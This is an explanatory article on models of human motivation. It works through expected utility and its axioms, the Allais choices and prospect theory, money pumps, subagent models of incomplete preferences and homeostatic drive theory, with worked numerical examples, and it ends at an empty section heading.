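# Models of human motivation: expected utility, drives and goals with hidden states

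## What the models are and how they can be compared

Human motivation is whatever starts, directs and sustains people's actions. Different disciplines model it differently. Economists and decision theorists usually treat a person as someone who ranks possible outcomes and picks the action with the best prospects. Physiologists and many psychologists start from the body's needs, such as food and warmth, and treat action as a way of keeping those needs in check. Neuroscientists who study learning look at signals of pleasure, pain and surprise, and at how these change later behaviour. Other researchers focus on social feelings, or on the goals that people adopt and keep. The models overlap, and part of the dispute is whether they are rivals at all.

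An office worker might turn down lunch at noon, want it badly at two, and still stay at her desk to finish a report.

An expected-utility theorist would say that her circumstances changed between noon and two but her preferences did not. She has a single ranking of outcomes, detailed enough to place eating while hungry above eating while full, and finishing the report with a late lunch above both. A drive theorist would point to her body's energy supply, which was near its normal level at noon and had dropped by two. As it fell further below normal, the push to eat grew. This explains her hunger well, but it doesn't explain why she stayed put unless something else was pushing her harder.

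On the reward-learning account, she has learned from experience to expect that eating when hungry will feel good and that finishing a report will bring relief or praise. A theorist of innate social drives would say that her manager's praise matters to her because caring about it is built in, roughly as hunger is. On the view that goals belong to a hidden inner state, she took on the goal of finishing the report at some point in the morning and still has it. A colleague who was equally hungry and had the same manager, but had never taken on that goal, would be eating in the canteen.

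All of these explanations fit what she did, but it is easy to fit an explanation to behavior after the fact. Comparing the models requires clearly defined terms and a way to score their predictions.

### The basic terms

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

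EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every outcome o that action A might lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker who can take an umbrella or leave it, with a 0.6 chance of rain. Taking it means being dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has two possible outcomes: wet, worth 0, or dry with free hands, worth 10. Leaving it therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking the umbrella wins.

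Now suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 2 (wet), 4 (encumbered) and 8 (free). Their order is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. So when outcomes are uncertain, the better choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, preserves both and never changes which choice is better.

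Classic utilitarians such as Bentham and Mill treated utility as a measure of pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists mostly use the word for a measure of preference alone, so a utility function can also describe someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinner.

A drive is an internal push to act that grows as some need goes unmet. A set point is the value of an internal variable, such as body temperature, that a system acts to restore. Reward is an internal signal that something good or bad has just happened, from which the agent learns. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define drive as the body's distance from its set points and the reward of an outcome as the fall in drive it causes. On that definition, food is rewarding to the office worker at two, but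 if she is exactly at her set point at noon, a meal then carries her past it and counts as a punishment.

Keramati and Gutkin combined set-point models with reinforcement learning (RL) to fill a gap in each. Set-point models could account for a simple corrective response like "go eat", but not for how an animal turns it into a workable strategy in an uncertain world. RL, which is learning by trial and error which actions lead to more reward, explained the strategy but took the reward as given.

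The simplest RL model keeps an estimated value Q for each option and revises it after each try. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, write the rule as

new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

Here r is the reward received, and the bracket is the prediction error, which is r minus the expected reward. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this error added to the estimate. If the office worker expects 5 from the canteen, gets a meal worth 8 and has a learning rate of 0.2, her estimate rises to 5.6. A second rule turns the estimated values into probabilities of choosing each option, so she usually picks the option with the higher value but sometimes picks the other.

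A goal is a represented state of affairs that a person acts to bring about or maintain. People easily confuse goals with rewards. *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, describes rewards as shaping the circuits inside an agent, and goals as representations that the agent can use in planning. Someone who refuses a sweet because eating it would strengthen a bad habit is planning around her own rewards.

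In *On Goal-Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses "goal-model" to mean a representation of how one wants the world to be, built like a model of how the world is. He describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function can score any possible world, but usually on only a few simple features. An architect with a cathedral in mind has a detailed picture of one ideal, but may have no sensible way to score a lesser cathedral. Ngo calls the idea inchoate.

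A hidden state is a set of internal variables that an observer cannot see. These variables carry information from the past and affect the next action. Hunger is a hidden state, and an office worker's goal of finishing a report is also hidden from anyone watching.

### Two senses of "recursive"

A model can be recursive in time. The hidden state at each step then depends on its own previous value and on new experience:

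new state = f(old state, new experience)

and the new state sets the probabilities of the next action. A recurrent neural network (RNN) has this design. In the network that Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, fitted to people's choices, the activity of the inner units on one trial becomes an input on the next. The state should be kept apart from the model's parameters, as Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, point out. The state changes from trial to trial, while the parameters stay fixed and specify how it changes. The office worker's hunger is part of her state; the speed at which she gets hungry is a parameter.

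Ji-An and colleagues note that ordinary RL models also update a state in this way, with estimated values as the state, and so do models of ideal reasoning, with beliefs as the state. An expected-utility maximiser also revises her beliefs when she gets new information, but her utility function stays the same. The essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* uses "VNM-agent" for an entity that maximises one utility function that never changes, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out the axioms of expected utility. So when someone proposes a recursive hidden-state model as an alternative, the claim to test is that the variables that change include goals.

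"Recursive" can also mean nested, with one goal setting the target for another. In an example from a commenter on Ngo's essay, wanting to see family leads to the goal of going to Chicago, then to booking a flight, and then to the small actions of booking. Ngo puts identity at the top of such chains, because people tend to choose goals and plans that fit their picture of themselves. The office worker wants to be someone who keeps her word, so she has to send the report by three. To do that she has to finish the last table, so she stays in the chair.

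Either property can occur without the other. A gambler who only tracks the payoffs of two slot machines updates a state over time but needs no nested goals. A heating timer that sets the target for a thermostat forms a nested system that doesn't learn. People probably combine the two properties. The commenter adds that a problem with a lower-level goal can make someone reconsider a higher-level one, as when there are no flights to Chicago. In that case, the nested goals are part of the state that experience updates.

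### Prediction, mechanism and advice

What predicts a person's behaviour, what goes on in her brain, and how she ought to choose are separate questions, though people often use one theory to answer all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes expected utility as a theory of how people should decide, as a theory of how they do decide, and as a way to predict their choices that may work even if it gets their psychology wrong. These uses are easy to confuse in economics. *Rationality preferences and utility theory*, a chapter on models of choice, observes that many of the field's generalisations about how people choose are also claims about how they ought to choose.

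Whether expected utility theory predicts behaviour, whether people should follow it, and whether the brain calculates expected utilities are separate questions. The theory makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, but this does not settle whether people should follow it. The theory also does not require anyone to calculate. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies only which acts to choose, not the process that leads to them. A person who brushes her teeth from habit may be maximising expected utility quite well. So a failure to find expected-utility calculations in the brain would not refute the theory as a predictor, and accurate predictions would not show that the brain does these calculations.

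The dispute over models of motivation is mainly about how well they predict behavior and whether they correctly describe the mechanism that produces it. Arguments about how people should choose come up mostly when someone offers them as evidence of how people do choose.

### How to score a prediction

Most models of choice assign a probability to each option. The crudest way to score them is by accuracy, the share of choices in which the person took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the chance level. An accuracy of 60 percent is good if people choose equally often among four options, but poor if there are only two and people choose one of them much more often than the other.

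Log-likelihood uses more of the information. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the choices the person actually made. A perfect score is 0, and worse predictions give more negative totals. Researchers often flip the sign and average over choices, so lower is better.

Suppose two models predict, on each of four days, whether the office worker will stay at her desk. Model A assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to what she did. Model B assigns 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4.

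| | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Typical probability per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 of 4 | −2.62 | 0.52 |
| Model B | 3 of 4 | −1.99 | 0.61 |
| Coin toss | 2 of 4 on average | −2.77 | 0.50 |

The models are equally accurate. Model A's log-likelihood is only slightly better than a coin flip's, because the model gave a low probability to what happened on the fourth day, and this greatly lowers the log-likelihood. The last column shows the fourth root of the product of the four probabilities, a measure that *Condition interference in rats performing a choice task* applied to rats choosing between left and right.

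Flexible models, which have many adjustable parameters, tend to score well for a good reason and a bad one. The good reason is that they can capture patterns that a simple model must treat as noise. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) compared a standard model of exploratory choice with several neural networks on a scale where 0 is the score of a null model and 1 is perfect prediction. The standard model scored 0.217, and the networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385.

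A model can fit well only because it overfits, meaning that it matches chance features of one set of data. Wilson and Collins give the extreme example of a "model" with one parameter per choice, each set to the choice the person made. This model fits the data perfectly but can't predict the person's later choices.

The solution is to test the model on held-out data, meaning people or choices that the researchers did not use to fit it. Eckstein and colleagues held out people, which tests whether a model can predict the choices of new people. They trained their models on 690 participants, used 86 more to settle design choices such as the size of the network, and computed the final scores on another 86. The recurrent network predicted 68.3 percent of the last group's choices, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Ji-An and colleagues studied individual animals and held out stretches of each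 animal's trials, which tests whether a model still works for the same individual at another time.

When held-out data are scarce, researchers may instead penalise models for extra parameters. The Bayesian Information Criterion doubles the negative log-likelihood and adds the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of choices, so a lower score is better. Over 100 choices between two options, the memorising model scores about 461 and a coin toss about 139, which correctly ranks the coin toss higher. These penalties are rough, however, and Ji-An and colleagues judged them unsuitable for their networks, which had 40 to 80 parameters even with only one or two units, compared with 2 to 10 for the classical models. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the simpler models, and did worse than them with much less data.

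Even a properly computed held-out score measures only how well a model predicts. Wilson and Collins describe a simulated learner facing a task in which the good option periodically turns bad. A model that repeats past choices fits the learner's behaviour better than one that responds to wins and losses, because the learner often repeats itself. But the repeating model ignores reward, and when the researchers run it on its own, it never switches to the new good option.

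Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations*, used artificial choosers with a known inner rule to test whether models that predict choices well also capture the mechanism behind them. Xie fitted several models to the choices, then replaced the rewards in each chooser's history with another chooser's and measured how the predictions changed. When reward learning drove the choices, a fine-tuned language model predicted them better than a simple RL model, with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.392 against 0.556. But the simple model's probabilities shifted more like the true rule's (an error of 0.407 against 0.539), perhaps partly because it updated values in the same way. In a second task, with rewards spread over a grid, the language model did better on both measures.

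## The case for people as expected-utility maximisers

Expected utility theory owes much of its standing in economics to a theorem. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences meet a few conditions, she chooses exactly as if she were maximising the expected value of a utility function. If real people meet those conditions, even roughly, we can predict what they do from one stable ranking of outcomes, whatever goes on inside them.

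### The four axioms

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery with only one outcome. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the conditions, or axioms, in their exact form. In plain words they are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person likes one at least as much as the other. She may be indifferent between them, but she is never unable to compare them.
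- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and is worse than Y when Z is likely enough.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, then she prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z to a gamble that gives Y with the same probability and otherwise Z. Both gambles contain the same chance of Z, so Z makes no difference.

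Some utility function fits a person's preferences, meaning that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, if and only if her preferences satisfy all four axioms.

We can derive a person's utilities from her preferences. We set the utility of the best outcome at 1 and that of the worst at 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which she is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and taking a gamble with a chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The walker who put wet at 0, encumbered at 5 and dry with free hands at 10 would be indifferent between carrying the umbrella and tossing a coin between getting wet and staying dry with free hands.

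Continuity guarantees that, for each outcome, there is a probability p at which a person finds the outcome exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. This p is the outcome's utility. Independence implies that if every outcome in a complicated lottery is replaced with its equivalent gamble, she will like the new lottery exactly as much as the old one. The new lottery gives only the best or the worst outcome, and its overall chance of the best is the original lottery's expected utility. Completeness and transitivity ensure that she can rank every lottery this way without contradicting herself.

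Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in a casino. Leonard Savage extended the theory to events like tomorrow's rain, for which nobody supplies the odds. He derived a person's probabilities, as well as her utilities, from her preferences. If she would rather have a prize that pays out when it rains than the same prize when it stays dry, she treats rain as more likely than not. Comparing the rain bet with bets on coins and dice gives a specific probability. If her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, calculated from these probabilities and utilities.

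### Why economists took the theory to describe people

The mathematics does not show that people satisfy the axioms. Economists came to treat the theory as a description of how people choose partly because it was useful. In *Choice Under Uncertainty*, Machina recalls a time when the theory was considered one of the "success stories" of economic analysis, with solid foundations and a growing list of applications.

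Insurance shows how the theory works. Suppose a woman has £10,000 and faces a 10 percent chance of losing £7,500 of it. Her utility is the square root of her wealth, so each extra pound matters less to her the richer she is. Without insurance, her expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. A sure £9,025 also has a utility of 95, so she would pay up to £975 for full cover. Her average loss is only £750, so an insurer can charge a price between the two and both gain. Economists call her risk-averse, which in this theory means only that her utility curve flattens as her wealth rises.

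According to *Risk and choice*, expected utility is still the most widely used theory of risk and uncertainty, especially outside pure decision theory. Paul Samuelson used risk aversion to explain why investors gain from diversifying, and James Tobin used it to explain why they hold cash. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, and separately Harry Markowitz, proposed utility curves that are concave in some ranges and convex in others, so that the same person could sensibly buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

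Models of consumer demand use the same idea without the gambles. A shopper with a fixed budget picks the bundle of goods she ranks highest, and economists work out how her purchases will change with prices and income. The success of these models is good evidence that people's preferences are fairly orderly. It is weaker evidence for expected utility, because the models need only a ranking of bundles and not the independence axiom.

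Friedman answered the objection that nobody does these calculations by arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. For example, we can predict the arrangement of leaves on a tree well by assuming that each leaf tries to catch as much sunlight as possible. We can also predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming that he solves the equations for the balls' paths, though neither assumption is literally true. In *Economics versus psychology*, Schilirò (2017) presents Friedman and Savage's 1948 paper on risk as part of the separation of economics from psychology.

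Simple mechanisms can often produce the result that the theory predicts. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* borrows an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. A fielder can catch a flying ball without working out its trajectory. If he keeps moving so that his angle to the ball stays within a certain range, he will end up where it lands.

Friedman's argument makes the theory depend entirely on its predictions. He pointed out that the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather, and that specifying where a formula works is part of the theory. If people regularly choose against expected utility in some kind of case, the theory's predictions fail there, and it is no defence to say that people were only supposed to choose as if they were maximising expected utility.

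Neuroeconomists, who record brain activity during choices, have offered a defence based on how the brain makes those choices. They argue that to choose between a snack and a sum of money, the brain has to value both on one scale, a "common currency". Imaging studies have found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, rises with how much a person values an option, whether it is food or money. This is evidence that people can trade off very different things. But expected utility requires much more than a common scale. The value of a meal on that scale could fall once the person has eaten, and the brain could still combine values with probabilities in a way that breaks the independence axiom.

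### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence against independence is an example the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave 72 people a version with moderate sums. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, and a typical family then took home about 3,000 a month.

| | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | A: 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
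| | B: 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| Problem 2 | C: 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |
| | D: 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |

Both popular choices look reasonable. In Problem 1, an extra 100 does not seem worth a small chance of getting nothing. In Problem 2, the person will probably get nothing anyway, so she may as well go for the bigger prize.

No utility function allows both. Set the utility of nothing to 0, which changes no choice. Preferring B to A means

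u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400)

and subtracting 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500).

Preferring C to D means

0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400).

These contradict each other however risk-averse the person is, because the algebra assumes nothing about the shape of the utility curve. Problem 2 is Problem 1 with a 66 percent chance of 2,400 removed from both options, and under the independence axiom, this removal should not change the preference.

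Kahneman and Tversky report that 61 percent of respondents made the popular choice in both problems. (If the same 72 people answered both, the overlap could not be lower than 65 percent, so either the groups differed slightly or the figure is a little off. It is a majority in any case.)

Kahneman and Tversky got the same kind of result when they asked 95 people a simpler pair of questions. In the first, 80 percent of people chose a sure 3,000 over an 80 percent chance of 4,000. In the second, which divided both probabilities by four, 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. The first preference requires the utility of 3,000 to be more than four-fifths of the utility of 4,000, and the second requires it to be less.

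The pattern reversed for losses. When people had to choose between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000, 92 percent chose the gamble, although it loses more on average. A general liking for certainty can't explain this, since it would make the sure loss more attractive.

In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky offered two groups the same final outcomes, described differently. They told one group to imagine having just received 1,000, and offered them a choice between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000. The second group imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were therefore choosing between a sure 1,500 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84 percent took the sure option, while in the second 69 percent gambled.

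People's answers also contradict the theory in its best-known application, insurance. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine a policy they found barely worth its price, then offered them a "probabilistic" alternative, which 80 percent refused. Under this alternative, they would pay half the premium. After any damage, they would have a 50 percent chance of paying the other half and receiving full cover, and a 50 percent chance of getting their money back and bearing the loss.

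According to expected utility theory, the woman with £10,000 should have accepted the probabilistic policy. At a premium of £975 she is indifferent between full cover and none, since each has an expected utility of 95. The probabilistic policy leaves her with £9,512.50 if there is no damage (90 percent), £9,025 if there is damage and the insurer pays (5 percent), and £2,500 if there is damage and it doesn't (5 percent). Its expected utility is slightly higher, at about 95.03. Kahneman and Tversky prove that anyone who is risk-averse and indifferent between full cover and none should prefer the probabilistic policy, whatever the exact shape of their utility curve. The curvature that explained why people insure therefore wrongly predicts that she will accept.

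The choices were hypothetical and made mostly by students and academics, and Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that this raised doubts about how far the results generalise. Later evidence removes some of the doubt. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers a pair of bets on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index, and 53 percent showed the Allais pattern. So did 46 percent of 98 Stanford students betting on a football game. One in ten of those students, picked at random, received the winnings from a choice. Tversky and Kahneman also cite experiments by Colin Camerer with several hundred subjects, in which people gave essentially the same answers whether or not they played their gambles for real.

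Savage's version has its own problem. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. *Bounded Rationality* explains that many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The first preference implies that they think red is more likely than green, and the second implies the opposite. People seem to dislike betting when they don't know the odds, and no single set of probabilities can explain both preferences if they care only about the money.

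### What prospect theory changes

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a replacement called prospect theory. In their model a person first simplifies the options, for example by ignoring whatever they have in common. She then scores each option and takes the one with the highest score:

V = Σ w(p) × v(x)

Here x is a gain or loss measured from a reference point, which is usually what the person has now. The value function v replaces utility, and the decision weight w(p) replaces probability.

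The 1992 paper put numbers on both functions, using choices by 25 graduate students. For the median student they were:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61) for gains, with 0.69 in place of 0.61 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra pound she wins or loses count for slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. The students said they would need a median prize of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

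The weights are larger than the probabilities for small chances and smaller for large ones. For gains, a 1 percent chance gets a weight of about 0.06, a 50 percent chance about 0.42 and a 99 percent chance about 0.91. Moving from 99 percent to certainty adds about 0.09, while moving from 33 to 34 percent adds only about 0.005. This is why the last 1 percent matters much more in Allais's first problem than in his second.

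The same numbers reproduce the majority's choices between 3,000 and 4,000. The value of 3,000 is about 0.78 of the value of 4,000. An 80 percent chance of 4,000 has a weight of 0.61, which is below 0.78, so the sure 3,000 is preferred. When the chances drop to 20 percent for 4,000 and 25 percent for 3,000, the weights are 0.26 and 0.29. Their ratio is 0.90, which is above 0.78, so the larger prize is preferred. Expected utility theory uses the probabilities themselves, whose ratio is 0.8 in both choices, so it does not predict the switch.

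The 1992 version also fixed a flaw in the original, whose weights could give a plainly worse option a higher score. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people noticed such options and rejected them. The 1992 version avoids the problem by applying the weights to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, instead of to each outcome separately. For a gamble with only one prize, the two versions are the same.

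Prospect theory keeps much of expected utility. It still gives each option a single number, calculated as a sum of values multiplied by weights, and the person still picks the option with the highest number. It has no separate drives or goals. *Bounded Rationality* argues that the real alternative to prospect theory is the narrow model common in economics, in which people care only about money and goods, and that a broader theory could let them care about gains and losses as such. Cases in which merely rewording a problem changes the choice are harder to explain this way, since most people would deny that they care about the wording.

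The reference point is the most important change for a theory of motivation, because it depends on the person's history. Kahneman and Tversky imagine a businessman who has lost 2,000 and can now take either a sure 1,000 or an even chance of 2,000. If he has got used to the loss, he sees two possible gains and tends to play safe. If he hasn't, he sees a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or nothing, and is more likely to gamble. Two men with the same money and the same offer can therefore choose differently because their reference points differ. An observer can't see the reference point, so it is a hidden state in the sense of the previous section.

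### Money pumps

Defenders of the axioms have another argument, which is that people who break them can lose money for nothing.

Suppose the office worker prefers soup to a sandwich, a sandwich to a salad and a salad to soup, each strongly enough to pay 10p to swap. She is holding a salad. A colleague offers her a sandwich for the salad and 10p, then soup for the sandwich and 10p, then the original salad for the soup and 10p. She accepts each trade. She now has the salad she started with and is 30p poorer, and he can repeat the trades as long as her preferences stay the same.

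Philosophers call this a money pump. The argument is persuasive against circular preferences, but it does not follow that everyone who avoids such losses maximises expected utility. Thornley points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only connects the axioms with a utility function and has nothing to do with exploitation. Showing that breaking an axiom leads to losses requires a separate argument with its own assumptions. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but Thornley notes that those for transitivity, continuity and independence assume that preferences are complete.

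Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot if it gains an extra dollar. But if she has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may have no preference, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. In that case she has no ranking of the two, because if she were indifferent, the extra dollar would have made her prefer the egg.

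Economists have begun to look for such gaps in real choices. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility instead of a single number, which allows for options that a person can't compare. They show how to use aggregate data to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, and apply their methods to the 2018 mid-term elections in Ohio.

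A gap in preferences can also lead to a loss. Suppose the woman starts with the egg and a dollar. Someone offers her the album in exchange for both, and she might accept because she has no preference either way. He then offers her the egg without the dollar for the album, and she might accept again. She would then be a dollar worse off than when she started.

But she did not have to make both swaps. Thornley's solution is never to take an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. She has given up the egg and the dollar, so she keeps the album. This policy protects her against every money pump of this kind. It also never makes her act against a preference, provided she can see the coming offers and her firm preferences are transitive.

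It does require her to remember. Another woman with the same tastes who had owned the album all along could reasonably swap it for the egg. The two women have the same possessions and face the same offer, so any difference between them must come from what happened earlier.

### Subagents and path-dependent preferences

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, built a model of motivation on preferences that depend on what a person already has. He describes someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom when she has pepperoni, and mushroom to pepperoni when she has mushroom. She likes either one more than plain cheese, and both toppings together most of all. No series of trades can bring her back to where she started, because she refuses every swap between pepperoni and mushroom, but no utility function over toppings describes her preferences.

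A committee of two is choosing a pizza. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, and either can veto a change. Both agree to move from plain cheese to either topping, but whoever would lose their topping blocks any swap between the two. Wentworth calls such members subagents, and argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles.

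Path-dependent preferences fit the same scheme. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits "New York" into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia", which look the same from outside but differ in their hidden state. His main example is a financial market, where each trader may have a utility function but the market as a whole does not, because its behaviour depends on how past trades have divided the wealth.

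From this he hypothesised that human behaviour, which looks highly path-dependent, should resemble the choices of a committee more than those of a single maximiser. The idea is attractive, and many people do feel pulled in several directions at once. But his evidence was thin, and he had no experiment. His model also leaves out probability, so it can't explain the Allais choices, which violate independence rather than the completeness that a committee with vetoes gives up.

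Four years later Wentworth withdrew part of the argument. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, he accepts that incomplete preferences lead to a worse strategy, because the subagents could do better by signing a contract. For example, two friends share a pizza and rate the toppings as follows.

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
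| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David get a few random offers to change the topping, and each can veto. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. They can do better by agreeing in advance that John will sometimes allow the switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David will sometimes allow the switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. This exchanges some chance of mushroom for an equal chance of pepperoni. If 10 percentage points shift from mushroom to pepperoni, each friend gains 0.1 in expected utility.

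With such a contract, John and David together rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so their joint preferences are complete. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any system with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them until a single utility function describes it. They call the argument intuitive but not fully rigorous. They note that it depends on John and David looking ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, agreeing on which offers are likely to come up, and bargaining successfully.

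Petersen (2023) replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a rule for choosing between plans. His agent follows a plan that no other available plan strictly beats, and avoids any that were beaten by a plan she could have chosen earlier. He proves that, under conditions he specifies, she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when she is uncertain about what will happen, and that her preferences can stay incomplete. He compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, even though it never preferred hay to water. A commenter on the essay objected that under this rule the agent still fills in all her missing preferences, only at the first step, when she picks her plan.

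Much of this disagreement is about what counts as having a utility function. Petersen has shown that gaps in someone's preferences need not leave her worse off if she plans well. Wentworth and Lorell have shown that a committee that considers trades one at a time can miss improvements all its members want, and that advance agreements can recover them. Neither result undermines the argument against circular preferences, but we can no longer safely infer that someone who can't be exploited has a single utility function.

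### What exploitability implies about real behaviour

Even a person who satisfied all the axioms might not have goals in any ordinary sense. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, makes this point about artificial agents, using the examples of a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Neither seems to want anything, yet nobody can exploit them, and each maximises some utility function, because a function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else will always fit. Shah grants that an agent with an explicit utility function inside it would probably pursue goals, but that depends on the agent's internal mechanism, which an observer can't infer from coherent choices.

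In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against Shah that coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah's examples show that coherence does not logically require goals, but they leave open whether the agents that actually come about will have them.

For people, too, the serious version of the argument is that losses push them towards consistent preferences. Someone who keeps losing money by trading in circles may notice and stop, or go out of business. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to correct inconsistent preferences once they saw them, but added that in many situations people never get the chance. Just over half of the money managers in the 1992 study made the Allais choices, even though mistakes about risk should lose them money or clients.

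A money pump also needs someone to operate it, and people's other habits can interfere with it. Take a person who prefers a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000, but prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Give her a ticket that pays 3,000 if she gets through a draw with a 25 percent chance of success. Before the draw, she should pay a small fee to replace the 3,000 with an 80 percent chance of 4,000, since this gives her a 20 percent chance of 4,000 overall. If she gets through, she should pay again to change back. She would then have her original 3,000, less two fees. If she failed the draw, she would have lost one fee.

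Kahneman and Tversky gave almost exactly this two-stage game to 141 people, who had to choose before the first draw. Seventy-eight percent chose the 3,000. They ignored the first draw because both options shared it, so they would have refused the first exchange and kept their money. Ignoring the draw itself departs from expected utility, but here it protects them from exploitation. A trader could make money from them only by presenting the first exchange as a plain choice between a 20 percent and a 25 percent chance of winning, and revealing the two stages afterwards.

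## Drives as distance from a set point

Expected utility theory takes a person's preferences as given. It can represent the office worker wanting soup more at two o'clock than at noon, but it does not explain the change. Set-point models attribute it to her body's needs.

### From homeostasis to drive reduction

In the 1920s the American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" for the way the body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Some of this regulation is automatic, as when a cold person shivers, and some requires behaviour, as when she puts on a coat.

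The psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on this idea in 1943. In his theory, a need is a departure from the body's best state. The need produces a drive, which pushes the animal to act, and any action that reduces the drive becomes more likely in future. Drive reduction was the leading theory of motivation in psychology through the 1940s and 1950s.

Keramati and Gutkin's first paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), describes three serious gaps in drive theory. Animals often eat and drink before they have any measurable deficit. Food that bypasses the mouth often fails to reward them, although it reduces the deficit just as well. Rats, for example, quickly learned to run down an alley for milk they could drink, but not for milk that went straight into their stomachs. The theory also assumed that an animal already knows which action will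 correct which deficit. Money was a further difficulty, because people work for it although it reduces no bodily need by itself.

### A map of the body's needs

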